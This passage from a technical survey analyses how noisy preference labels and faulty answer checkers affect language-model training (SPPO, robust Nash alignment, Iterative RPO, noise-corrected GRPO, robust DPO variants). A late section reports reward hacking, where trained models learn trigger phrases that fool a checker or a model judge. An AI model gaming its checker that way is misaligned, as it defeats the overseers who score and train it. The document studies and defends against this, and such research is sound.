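Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the method for which Wu and colleagues used iterative DPO as a baseline, approaches the equilibrium in rounds. In each round the current policy π_t writes several responses, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's average response, and the new policy is proportional to

π_t(y|x) × exp(η × probability that y beats π_t).

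In practice, training fits log(π/π_t) for each response to η(p − 1/2), where p is the response's estimated win probability. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss gives every response a finite target and explicitly raises the probability of winners.

If each update is exact and η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the average of the policies over T rounds approaches the equilibrium with an error of order 1/√T. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. The experiments used three rounds, set η to 1,000 and evaluated each round's policy rather than the average, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them.

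By the same argument as for SymPO, random flips at a single rate ε below one half do not change this equilibrium. Flips do affect the many Nash methods that add a KL penalty, because they multiply the differences in payoff by 1 − 2ε but leave the penalty unchanged. At ε = 0.3, this is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by 2.5.

A consistent bias is much worse. Suppose 55% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, but a preference model biased toward length estimates 45%. Without a penalty, the equilibrium under the true preferences is to always give the short answer, but SPPO converges to the equilibrium under the model's estimates, which is to always give the long one. The theorem covers the preferences that the algorithm receives and has no term for how far they are from the true ones.

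SPPO made better use of PairRM than iterative DPO. Over three rounds with Mistral-7B, SPPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.8% to 26.9% and then 28.5%, while DPO ended at 22.3%. SPPO's GSM8K score in the third round was 42.7%, slightly above the starting model's. Both methods used the same prompts and labeller, so SPPO did better with the same amount of labelling, but Wu and colleagues did not add any wrong labels.

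Later work proves convergence for the last policy, which is the one a developer would release. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that online IPO, which applies IPO's squared loss to fresh samples, amounts to self-play. Its last policy converges if the KL penalty is strong enough compared with how sharply the policy responds to changes in its weights. Under a weaker penalty, training may become unstable. Tiapkin and colleagues remove this condition by adding a second penalty that ties the policy to an earlier version of itself, though the equilibrium is still defined by the labeller's preferences. In practice, they use a moving average of past weights as the earlier version. This resembles TPMM-DPO's merging, except that the original reference policy also stays in place.

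### Robust Nash alignment

A majority of 51% can determine the whole equilibrium, though a slight error in the estimated preferences would reverse it. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, address this by letting an adversary change the preferences within a budget. The policy π maximises its win rate, less a KL penalty, against

the worst competing policy and the worst preferences within distance ρ of the estimated ones.

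The distance is the sum of KL divergences over all pairs of responses to a prompt. Turning a 52% majority into 48% adds 0.003 to the distance, while reducing a 75% majority to an even split adds 0.14. The adversary will therefore reverse narrow majorities first, and the best policy avoids depending on them. If the true preferences lie within the budget, the optimal worst-case value is a lower bound on how well the policy does, apart from the KL terms. This guarantee does not hold if a labeller's bias exceeds the budget.

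The exact problem is hard to solve, so Ahmed and colleagues solve a related game with four players: the policy, its competitor, the adversary that changes the preferences, and a multiplier that charges the adversary for its budget. After T steps, the worst-case value of the averaged policy is within the order of

1/√T + ργ

of the best possible, where γ is the smallest value allowed for the multiplier. These are optimisation steps on preferences that the algorithm already has, not rounds of labelling, and the theorem assumes a finite list of responses to each prompt.

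The second part of the bound does not shrink with more steps. The proof requires γ to be at least 1/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. In one experiment, τ is 0.05 and ρ is 0.2, so ργ is at least 1, which is as large as the whole range of possible win rates. A stronger penalty reduces this error but keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. A further assumption about the multiplier removes the error.

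Three experiments compare the method with NashMD, a self-play method that trusts the estimated preferences:

- In 60 artificial games, three responses formed a cycle with one narrow majority. When the adversary's budget was the same in training and testing, the robust policy had a better worst-case value in every game, by 0.016 to 0.049. With a large training budget and a small real change, it did worse than NashMD. This experiment solved the adversary's problem exactly and did not use the algorithm from the theorem.
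- For 8,000 film-review prompts, three simulated groups of annotators preferred detailed, concise or balanced continuations. Ahmed and colleagues varied the mix of groups and counted how often the robust policy won at least half of the comparisons with NashMD. It did so for at least 76.6% of mixes in all 25 combinations of training and test budgets. The measure is generous, since two identical policies would score 100%.
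- For summaries of Reddit posts, Qwen-1.5B learned from PairRM's preferences, and three other language models judged the results on 1,000 prompts. With two training budgets, this gave six comparisons. The robust policy won five, with win rates between 57.7% and 73.2%, and the sixth was close to even at 49.2%.

The test on summaries is the most realistic, because the judges' preferences differed from the training labels in ways nobody had designed. But no single budget was best for all three judges, and a developer would have to choose one before knowing how far the labels were from the truth. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of the experiments verifies the guarantees.

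Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, change the game's objective from the average win rate to a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so a policy that usually wins but occasionally fails badly scores lower. In their tests, safety improved with no significant loss in the preference win rate. This protects people whose preferences an average would hide, but only if the labels record those preferences correctly.

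## Reasoning tasks: how pairs are made and how results are scored

In the self-play experiments, a preference model such as PairRM picked the winning response. Labelling is easier in mathematics and programming, where an answer checker, a program or model that marks a final answer right or wrong, can label thousands of responses without anyone judging which is better. But a checker's mistakes rarely reverse a preference, so the theorems about flipped labels don't describe them well.

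### From checked answers to preference pairs

The best-known early method of this kind is Iterative RPO, which Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and the 7,500 or so school mathematics problems in GSM8K's training set. Each round had four steps:

1. Sample 30 solutions to each problem, each with written reasoning and a final answer.
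2. Mark a solution right if its final answer exactly matches the answer key.
3. Pair right solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs per problem.
4. Train on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, and use the new model as the starting point and reference policy for the next round.

The correct solutions for each problem included the human-written one, so even a problem the model never solved had a winner. Problems without a wrong solution were dropped. All four rounds used the same problems.

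The loss on a pair is the DPO loss plus a term that raises the probability of the winner:

loss = −log σ(m) − α × log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|,

where |y_w| is the winner's length in tokens and α is 1. The DPO loss depends only on the margin m, which can grow while both solutions become less likely. At β = 0.1, if the winner's log-probability falls by 20 and the loser's by 50, the margin is 3 and the loss is small, yet the model has become less likely to write the correct solution. Pang and colleagues saw the winners' probabilities fall in this way under plain DPO and rise with the extra term.

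The extra term also changes the effect of a wrong label. For a 100-token winner, it pushes the log-probability up with a constant strength of 0.01. DPO's push, β times the gradient weight, is 0.05 at the start and 0.005 at a margin of 3. The extra term is stronger once the margin passes 2.2. If the checker has accepted a wrong solution, the model keeps learning to copy it after the DPO loss has almost stopped pushing. The bounded losses described earlier would not limit the extra term.

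Over four rounds, GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%, slightly below supervised training on the human-written solutions (63.5%). The extra term therefore added 11 points on the same pairs, though the comparison does not include plain DPO over several rounds. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds, so new solutions from the improved model added about three points for a similar number of pairs. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

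GSM8K and MATH are now too easy to distinguish strong models, though they can still show whether a training method helps a small one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reports 74 to 78% on GSM8K for Qwen3-0.6B trained with correct rewards. This is close to the Iterative RPO result, which came from a model more than a hundred times larger. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a tenth of its labels wrong scored 83.6% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

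### One answer, many votes, many attempts

Single-sample accuracy, usually called pass@1, is the share of problems a model gets right with one answer. Majority voting samples many answers to each problem and scores the most common one. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

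Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@16 of nearly 100%, while the second stays at 50%. Pass@k therefore helps show how many of the problems a model can solve, but a high score doesn't mean the model is reliable. A model that is right once in twenty attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16, and a user would need some way to recognise the correct answer.

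The result of majority voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. A correct answer that comes up 30% of the time wins if the errors are scattered, but loses if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time. Voting can also provide some of the improvement that training would. On GSM8K, voting over 32 answers raised the untrained model's score from 55.6% to 70.7%, while the final Iterative RPO model scored 88.7% with the same number of votes. Training therefore added 26 points when models gave a single answer and 18 points with voting.

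Noisy training data can reduce how often a model succeeds on one attempt (pass@1) or how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts (such as pass@16). Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. When they corrupted 40% of the rewards, pass@1 fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but pass@16 matched the clean run. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model on wrong answers. It beat its starting model with one attempt but fell behind it, by up to 6.1%, with more. Reporting results for only one number of attempts would have hidden one of these losses.

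### Lucky answers and remembered questions

All these measures score only the final answer, not the reasoning, and so does the checker in Iterative RPO. A model that knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average, and about a fifth of its right answers will be guesses. In training, those correct guesses are treated as preferred solutions, so the model learns from their faulty reasoning. Guessing is less of a problem when the answer is a number, but a program can still pass its tests for the wrong reason. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes a logic benchmark on which trained models listed labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks.

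A model may also have seen the test questions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. In another study they cover, training the same Qwen model on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, and models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and memorised problems are one of three explanations. Whichever is right, a high score on an old benchmark after noisy training may reflect what the model had already learned before that training. This problem affects most of the field, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the synthesis use a Qwen model.

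### What checker errors do to a pair

Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the checker errs 10% of the time in each direction. Of 100 answers, it accepts 45 right and 5 wrong ones, and rejects 45 wrong and 5 right ones. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 0.9, and a rejected answer is wrong with probability 0.9. If one draws a winner from the accepted answers and a loser from the rejected ones, then

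- 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs have the right order
- 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% have the order reversed
- 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% compare two right answers
- 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% compare two wrong answers.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The last three rows use error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

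| Checker | Share of answers right | Right order | Reversed | Two right | Two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% errors each way | 50% | 81% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% errors each way | 10% | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| 10% errors each way | 90% | 49% | 1% | 49% | 1% |
| Rule-based | 50% | 91% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Rule-based | 90% | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Language model | 50% | 57% | 6% | 14% | 23% |

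Reversed pairs are rare throughout, and they cannot occur if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Most errors produce pairs with no correct order, which the random-flip model does not cover. In the first row, 1 in 82 of the pairs that do have an order is flipped, or 1.2%. Counting the other pairs as coin tosses that go wrong half the time raises the rate to 10%. No single ε describes both groups, and their proportions change as the model generating the answers improves, because an accurate model produces mostly pairs of two right answers.

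If the checker errs at random, pairs whose answers are both right or both wrong do little harm, because their labels cancel on average, but real errors follow patterns. One audit in the synthesis tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. If a checker accepts "1/2" and rejects "0.5", pairs of right answers that differ in this way train the model to write fractions, which does little harm. Pairs of two wrong answers are worse, because they train the model to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. On problems that the model solves 10% of the time, half of all accepted answers in the second row are wrong, and the extra term in Iterative RPO would train the model to copy them.

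A wrong entry in the answer key causes errors on only one problem. If the model sometimes gives the key's wrong answer, that answer always beats the correct solutions, as in the earlier attack on one medicine. If the model never gives it, no sampled solution can win and the problem normally has no effect. Iterative RPO is an exception because it would still use the human-written solution as a winner, so a faulty one would enter training even though the model would not have produced it.

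### Robust preference methods have few reasoning scores

In *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also build pairs from repeated sampling, using execution feedback. They choose pairs according to whether the model has learnt a problem well, learnt it wrongly or not learnt it yet, and they use the model's confidence to control how strongly each preference affects training. Across three reasoning tasks, the method improved on standard DPO by 3.6% overall. This result measures ordinary accuracy, not resistance to wrong labels.

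A later method, TLRS-DPO (Ji and Wan, 2026), looks for trouble within a response. For every token in the labelled loser, it computes how much more likely the token is under the policy than under the reference policy, and counts an increase as risk. Tokens whose risk is far above the response's median incur a penalty,

loss = DPO loss + λ × (weighted average risk of the selected tokens),

and the penalty grows over training. In mathematics, the idea is that a wrong solution may contain a few decisive mistakes, such as one bad number, among many harmless tokens.

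With no added noise, accuracy on GSM8K was 67.5% for TLRS-DPO and 58.3% for DPO. (Both scored higher, 80.7% and 72.4%, on a smaller subset that Ji and Wan used to test the parts of the method.) Ji and Wan also flipped 20% of training labels at random, which lowered the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9% for TLRS-DPO and 8.7% for DPO. This test does not show the effect on mathematics. There is reason for concern there, because when a label is reversed, the "loser" is the correct solution, and the penalty falls on the tokens that the policy has learnt to favour most. The method has no theorem that covers this case.

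The preference methods in the earlier sections have the same gap. The experiments that flipped labels, from rDPO to TPMM-DPO, measured rewards, rankings or win rates, while those that reported mathematics scores, for KLDPO and SPPO, did not flip any labels. Only studies of reinforcement learning, which does not use preference pairs, combine injected noise with reasoning scores.

### Correcting the checker's reward

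Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains directly on the checker's results. Its usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers whose normalized reward is positive and lowers the probability of those whose normalized reward is negative.

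Let u be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and v the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. The observed reward averages u for a wrong answer and 1 − v for a right one. One line covers both cases:

average observed reward = u + (1 − u − v) × true reward.

Solving for the true reward gives the correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − u) / (1 − u − v).

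Suppose 10% of wrong answers are accepted (u = 0.1) and 20% of right answers are rejected (v = 0.2). An accepted answer then scores 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one scores −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. When both error rates equal ε, the divisor 1 − u − v becomes 1 − 2ε, the same as in rDPO.

This correction has no effect in GRPO because it shifts and rescales every reward in the group by the same amounts. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the average and the scale when it divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the divisor. They subtract the variance contributed by the checker's errors from the variance of the corrected rewards, then divide by the square root of the result, which estimates the standard deviation under a perfect checker.

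The new divisor matters because noise shrinks the gradient more on some problems than on others. With the same error rates, uncorrected GRPO keeps 70% of the clean gradient on a problem that the model solves half the time, but 47% on one that it solves nine times in ten. The correction restores the relative weight each problem would have without noise.

Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, needs only the corrected reward, and its average gradient matches the clean one exactly if u and v are right. But when one pair of error rates applies to every problem, as in the experiments, the correction just multiplies all the centred rewards by 1/(1 − u − v). A developer could get the same objective, up to an overall scale, by leaving the rewards uncorrected and multiplying the KL penalty by 1 − u − v.

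El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with Dr. GRPO by flipping the checker's verdicts at known rates. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Model and benchmark | No noise | u = 0.1, v = 0.2 | Same, corrected | u = 0.3, v = 0.4 | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
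| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 |

The correction helped in every case but usually left accuracy below the clean run, as expected when rewards are right on average but individually noisy. At the higher error rates, an accepted answer gets 2.33 and a rejected one gets −1, whether or not it is correct. Unusually, Llama-3.2-1B beat its clean run by five points with mild noise and the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest a regularising effect. The KL penalty may also explain the gain, since it was in effect 30% weaker in the corrected run than in the uncorrected one. If the original penalty was too strong for this model, it would have hurt the clean run too. A clean run with a weaker penalty would settle the matter, but the comparison doesn't include one.

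In practice the developer has to estimate u and v. For GSM8K, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems for calibration and corrupted the answers to half of them. They tested each of two reward models on the resulting 747 right and 747 wrong answers. By their theorem, the estimate of 1 − u − v is within about 18% to 24% of the true value, with 95% confidence. One reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. Llama-3.2-1B trained with that reward model scored 52.5% without the correction and 59.2% with it. The theorem assumes that the calibration answers resemble those in training. A reward model may catch altered numbers in a correct solution more easily than a plausible mistake by the model being trained, which would make the estimate of u too low.

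### Does noise change the endpoint or only the speed?

Two guarantees appear to disagree on this question. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse RLVR as a competition between right and wrong ways of solving a problem. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer and J = 1 − u − v. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way, p changes at the rate

−η × J/s × p²(1 − p)²,

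where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the observed reward. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the model drifts. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Noise with a positive J therefore changes the speed of learning and not the endpoint.

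El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when J is positive, training with a noisy checker still improves on the reference policy but settles at a strictly lower accuracy than training with a perfect one. Their analysis includes a KL penalty, which the "rate, not fate" result omits. With the penalty, learning stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference policy, and noise weakens only the pull of the reward. Rad and colleagues derive a similar balance when they add the penalty to their equation. The two results are therefore compatible, and a developer who uses a KL penalty cannot rely on longer training to make up for a poor checker.

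Even without a penalty, training may take a long time. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² over training time t, but any false negatives slow this to 1/t. Late in training, reducing the error a hundredfold then takes a hundred times as long instead of ten times. The equation also gives no information about problems that the model never solves, because p then stays at 1.

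Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the problems at the first attempt. After two passes over the data, it solved 20.8% at J = 1, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.2% at J = −0.1. These results agree well with the predicted change of direction at J = 0. They do not test the endpoint, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

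At J = 0.3, false negatives alone did less damage (a score of 16.0%) than false positives alone (14.6%). *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found the opposite on GSM8K with two smaller Qwen models. The formula is consistent with both results. When a model solves 13% of problems and J is 0.3, s is smaller with false negatives alone, so learning is about 2.3 times as fast as with false positives alone. Above 50% accuracy, the order reverses. The second result would fit the formula if the Qwen models solve most GSM8K problems, though both gaps could have other causes.

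The GSM8K study also found that the accuracy gap between clean and noisy training persisted as compute increased. This counts against the idea that compute can replace a good checker. However, the researchers varied the number of answers per problem, not the length of training, so they did not test the predicted endpoint directly.

### Random errors

All these formulas assume that an error depends only on whether the answer is right, but how errors are distributed within a group also matters. Plesner and colleagues compared flipping the verdicts on a whole group of answers with flipping them one at a time. When a whole group is flipped, every answer's normalised reward changes sign, so the average over flips at rate ε is 1 − 2ε times the clean value. If all the answers in a group are right, flipping the group makes them all appear wrong, but their rewards are still equal, so the group has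 no effect on training.

Flipping individual labels creates reward differences between equally correct answers. If one label is flipped in a group of eight correct answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven +0.4, so training strongly discourages a correct solution. At a 10% flip rate, 57% of such groups have at least one flipped label.

The experiment supports the title claim of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* best for whole-group flips, the mildest pattern of noise. On 90 held-out Python problems, these flips lowered the average score by less than one point at rates up to 20%, although the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At a rate of 10%, flipping answers individually lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, and flipping tests individually lowered it to 85.4%. Each result comes from two runs.

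### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key recurs every time the problem comes up. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Trim-K) divided such errors into two types. An inactive wrong label is an answer that the model never gives, so every attempt at that problem is marked wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. An active wrong label is one that the model sometimes gives, and training rewards the model each time it does.

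Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, the answer key was replaced with a string the model was unlikely to write, and for active noise, with one of the model's current wrong answers. The table gives the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8%.

| Share of labels wrong | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, OLR |
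|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

At 90% noise, the model ended up worse than before training when the labels were active, but still gained 11 points from only 80 correctly labelled problems when they were inactive. The drop between 10% and 50% inactive noise is harder to explain. If inactive labels only waste data, then reducing the good problems from 720 to 400 lowered the score by eight points, while reducing them from 400 to 80 didn't lower it further. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

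OLR (online label refinement), the remedy in the table, replaces a label with the model's own most common answer if that answer has become more frequent over successive passes and has been the most common one for most of training so far. The method relies on learning from correctly labelled problems to improve answers on the mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens while the share of wrong labels is below a threshold. If a correct label on another problem helps a mislabelled problem half as much as its own wrong label hurts it, the threshold is one third. The proof also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. In the experiment with 50% active noise, more than 90% of the replacement labels were right. However, a misconception that becomes more common during training would also meet both conditions, and OLR would then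 use it as the label.

The study also tried a filter similar to ROPO's, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss. With 50% active noise, average accuracy fell to 18.1%, compared with 34.8% when examples were dropped at random. In RLVR, a low loss often means that all attempts at a problem received the same verdict, so the filter keeps the problems that provide the least training signal. A preference pair has a low loss when the policy ranks it as labelled, so this failure is not direct evidence against ROPO.

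Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys to test corrections that assume independent errors. They re-checked a dataset that earlier researchers had built from a model's wrong answers, and found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were correct or failed their other checks. This helps explain why earlier work found that training only on wrong answers did almost no harm. After they removed these cases, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the rest scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than with clean training, about the same as when any answer in the right format was rewarded. With half the labels wrong, five modified algorithms, including one that corrects the reward for known error rates, did no better than plain GRPO. Noise-corrected GRPO was not among the five, but it also assumes independent errors.

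Errors that nobody had planted also did damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models had 5 to 12% lower accuracy when trained on the original version than when trained on the corrected one.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The most damaging error can barely lower J at first. Suppose a checker never rejects a right answer and accepts a wrong one only if it contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of wrong answers. J is then 0.99. If the model solves 60% of problems, an attempt without the phrase scores 0.6 on average and an attempt with it scores 1. Training spreads the phrase until every wrong answer contains it, and J falls to zero. The analysis by Rad and colleagues allows J to change over time but does not include this feedback. Preference pairs built with the same checker would have the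 same flaw, since answers with the phrase would always win.

Gupta and Joshi collect several cases of scoring errors. In one controlled study, pass@1 was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with one that accepted answers opening with "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing the word "python". With a language model as judge, 94% of one model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. This also explains much of the apparent conflict between studies. Random flips mostly slow learning, wrong answer keys steadily lower accuracy, and errors that the model can trigger may stop or undo progress.

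No published study has tested the corrections for known error rates against triggers of this kind. Better checkers help more directly. One study in the synthesis trained a judge on phrases that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, although a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained one. In another study, consulting a trusted checker on every tenth step led to a delay instead of a halt. Preventing collapse required consulting it on every second step, and the model still kept writing the trigger.

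## How the methods compare with one another and with plain DPO

Chat and summarisation have no answer checker, so a developer who suspects wrong labels there has to clean the data or change the training method. The table lists the assumptions and conclusion of each method's theorem. It includes RW-DPO, the method for which Luo and colleagues derived their limit on detecting flipped labels.

| Method | Noise assumed | Needed in advance | What the theorem limits or shows | Policy covered by the proof | Extra cost over DPO |
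|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Random flips at one rate | Nothing | Share of new pairs misranked | One-token responses, two clusters of prompts | None |
| rDPO | Random flips at one rate, with or without an adversary who changes labels | ε | Suboptimality gap | Log-linear | Almost none |
| UDPO | Random flips at one rate | ε, or an upper limit if true preferences are certain | Ranking error, given how near the loss is to its minimum | Unrestricted | Almost none |
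| FA-DPO | Flip rate varies by pair | The right form of flip model | Correct minimiser if the flip rates are right | Unrestricted | Small regression, warm-up |
| R³M | A few wrong labels anywhere | Penalty λ | Error in the learned rewards | Finite table of rewards | Almost none |
| SymPO | Random flips at one rate | Nothing | Some gain over the reference policy, with unlimited data | Finite set of responses | None |
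| Hölder-DPO | A tiny share of wrong labels | Exponent k | Influence of an extreme wrong label | Policy at its clean optimum | None |
| ROPO | Random flips at one rate | Share to discard | Convergence of the objective | Unrestricted | Filtering, three new responses per discarded pair |
| RE-PO | One error rate per annotator | Starting reliability | Convergence of the reliability estimates | Perfectly calibrated | About 11% more training time |
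| RW-DPO | A fixed share of reversed labels | Two cut-offs | Direction of the weights, clearest flips | Linear, nearly certain preferences | A DPO run first |
| Mandal and colleagues | Adversary rewrites a share c of pairs | c | Suboptimality gap | Linear rewards | From one to about d⁵/c³ calls to a robust routine |
| Trim-K | Adversary reverses up to K labels | K | Distance from DPO on clean labels | Log-linear | One score per pair |
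| WDPO, KLDPO | Data shift within a radius | Radius | Distance from the ideal robust weights | Log-linear | Gradient penalty (WDPO), almost none (KLDPO) |
| Total-variation DPO | Data shift within a radius | Radius | Worst-case loss after a given number of steps | Log-linear | A solver for every batch |
| DPO-COV | Very little total corruption | λ and two other strengths | Penalised suboptimality gap | Rewards within fixed limits | Little on fixed data |

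The table omits Dr. DPO because its published inequality points in the wrong direction, and PLC-DPO and TPMM-DPO because they have no theorem. Only three rows bound the suboptimality gap, the measure closest to the quality of a policy's outputs. Of these three methods, the algorithm of Mandal and colleagues is impractical for language models, and DPO-COV's bound would hold equally well without the method's protection against wrong labels. The remaining method, rDPO, suits a developer who knows the flip rate.

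### One number per pair

For a given pair, the gradient of most of these losses is DPO's gradient multiplied by a weight. If the policy ranks similar pairs correctly by a margin of 3, one reversed label has as much weight as about 400 correct ones under KLDPO at τ = 1, 20 under DPO and 16 under R³M at λ = 0.75. The number is about 6 for rDPO, UDPO and RE-PO when they assume 10% errors, and 2.3 for ROPO. It is 1 for SymPO's sigmoid loss, Hölder-DPO at k = 2 and Dr. DPO at β′ = 1. Trim-K sets weights without using the margin. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns the weighting function by optimizing a second objective.

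RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit and divides each pair's margin by the typical spread of the margins. Labels consistent with the fit, or only mildly inconsistent with it, keep a reliability of exactly 1, and their pairs are used as in DPO. Stronger inconsistency lowers the reliability. A pair with reliability one half has no effect on training, and at zero the method trains on the reversed label. Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO finds the right direction even when a fixed share of labels is reversed, but only if the initial DPO fit already points roughly the right way and preferences become nearly certain as the dataset grows. In their language model tests with 10 to 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO beat DPO trained on clean labels. Correcting every flipped label would only have matched DPO on clean labels, so some of the gain must come from something else.

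KLDPO and total-variation DPO give extra weight to pairs with a high loss, in case they come from neglected users, while ROPO, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO give them less weight, in case the labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues, who proposed Trim-K, point out that giving these pairs less weight can also protect an attack, because once a policy has fitted the attacker's labels, the honest labels that contradict them have the high loss.

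A developer can check whether high-loss pairs are mislabeled by having several people relabel a sample of them. No theorem can settle this for a particular dataset. The detection limit that Luo and colleagues proved applies to a single annotation per pair, so extra annotations can reveal errors that can't be detected from the margin. If most of the sampled labels are right, the case for discounting such pairs is weak.

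When annotators sincerely disagree and split 60–40 between two responses, DPO reproduces that split, DPO-PRO may learn no preference from it, and rDPO, ROPO and SymPO exaggerate the majority's preference.

### How much noise plain DPO tolerates

The ranking bound of Im and Li covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a relative of DPO with a hinge loss, without any correction for noise. In their two-cluster model, d is the number of dimensions and γ measures how tight the clusters are. If the clusters are far enough apart and training stops while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value, the probability of misranking a new pair is at most of the order

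exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

provided that ε is at most ½ minus a constant times ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log n / n).

With the constant set to 1 and 60,000 pairs, the condition allows a flip rate ε of up to 46% for tight clusters (γ = 1) and 27% for loose ones (γ = 1/8). With 2,000 pairs, the limit for tight clusters falls to 31%, and the guarantee fails for loose clusters even on clean labels. For loose clusters, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor by which noise raises the number needed in the rDPO bound. The theory therefore gives little reason to prefer rDPO over plain DPO if a developer cares only about ranking pairs correctly, though the correction does matter for the size of the margin.

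Im and Li expect the theorem to hold when flip rates vary between pairs, with ε set to the average rate, but that seems too optimistic. Suppose 60% of the labels in one cluster are reversed and none in the other, for an average of 30%. If the clusters are less than about 100 degrees apart, the first training step pushes the model towards the wrong answer for most pairs in the noisy cluster.

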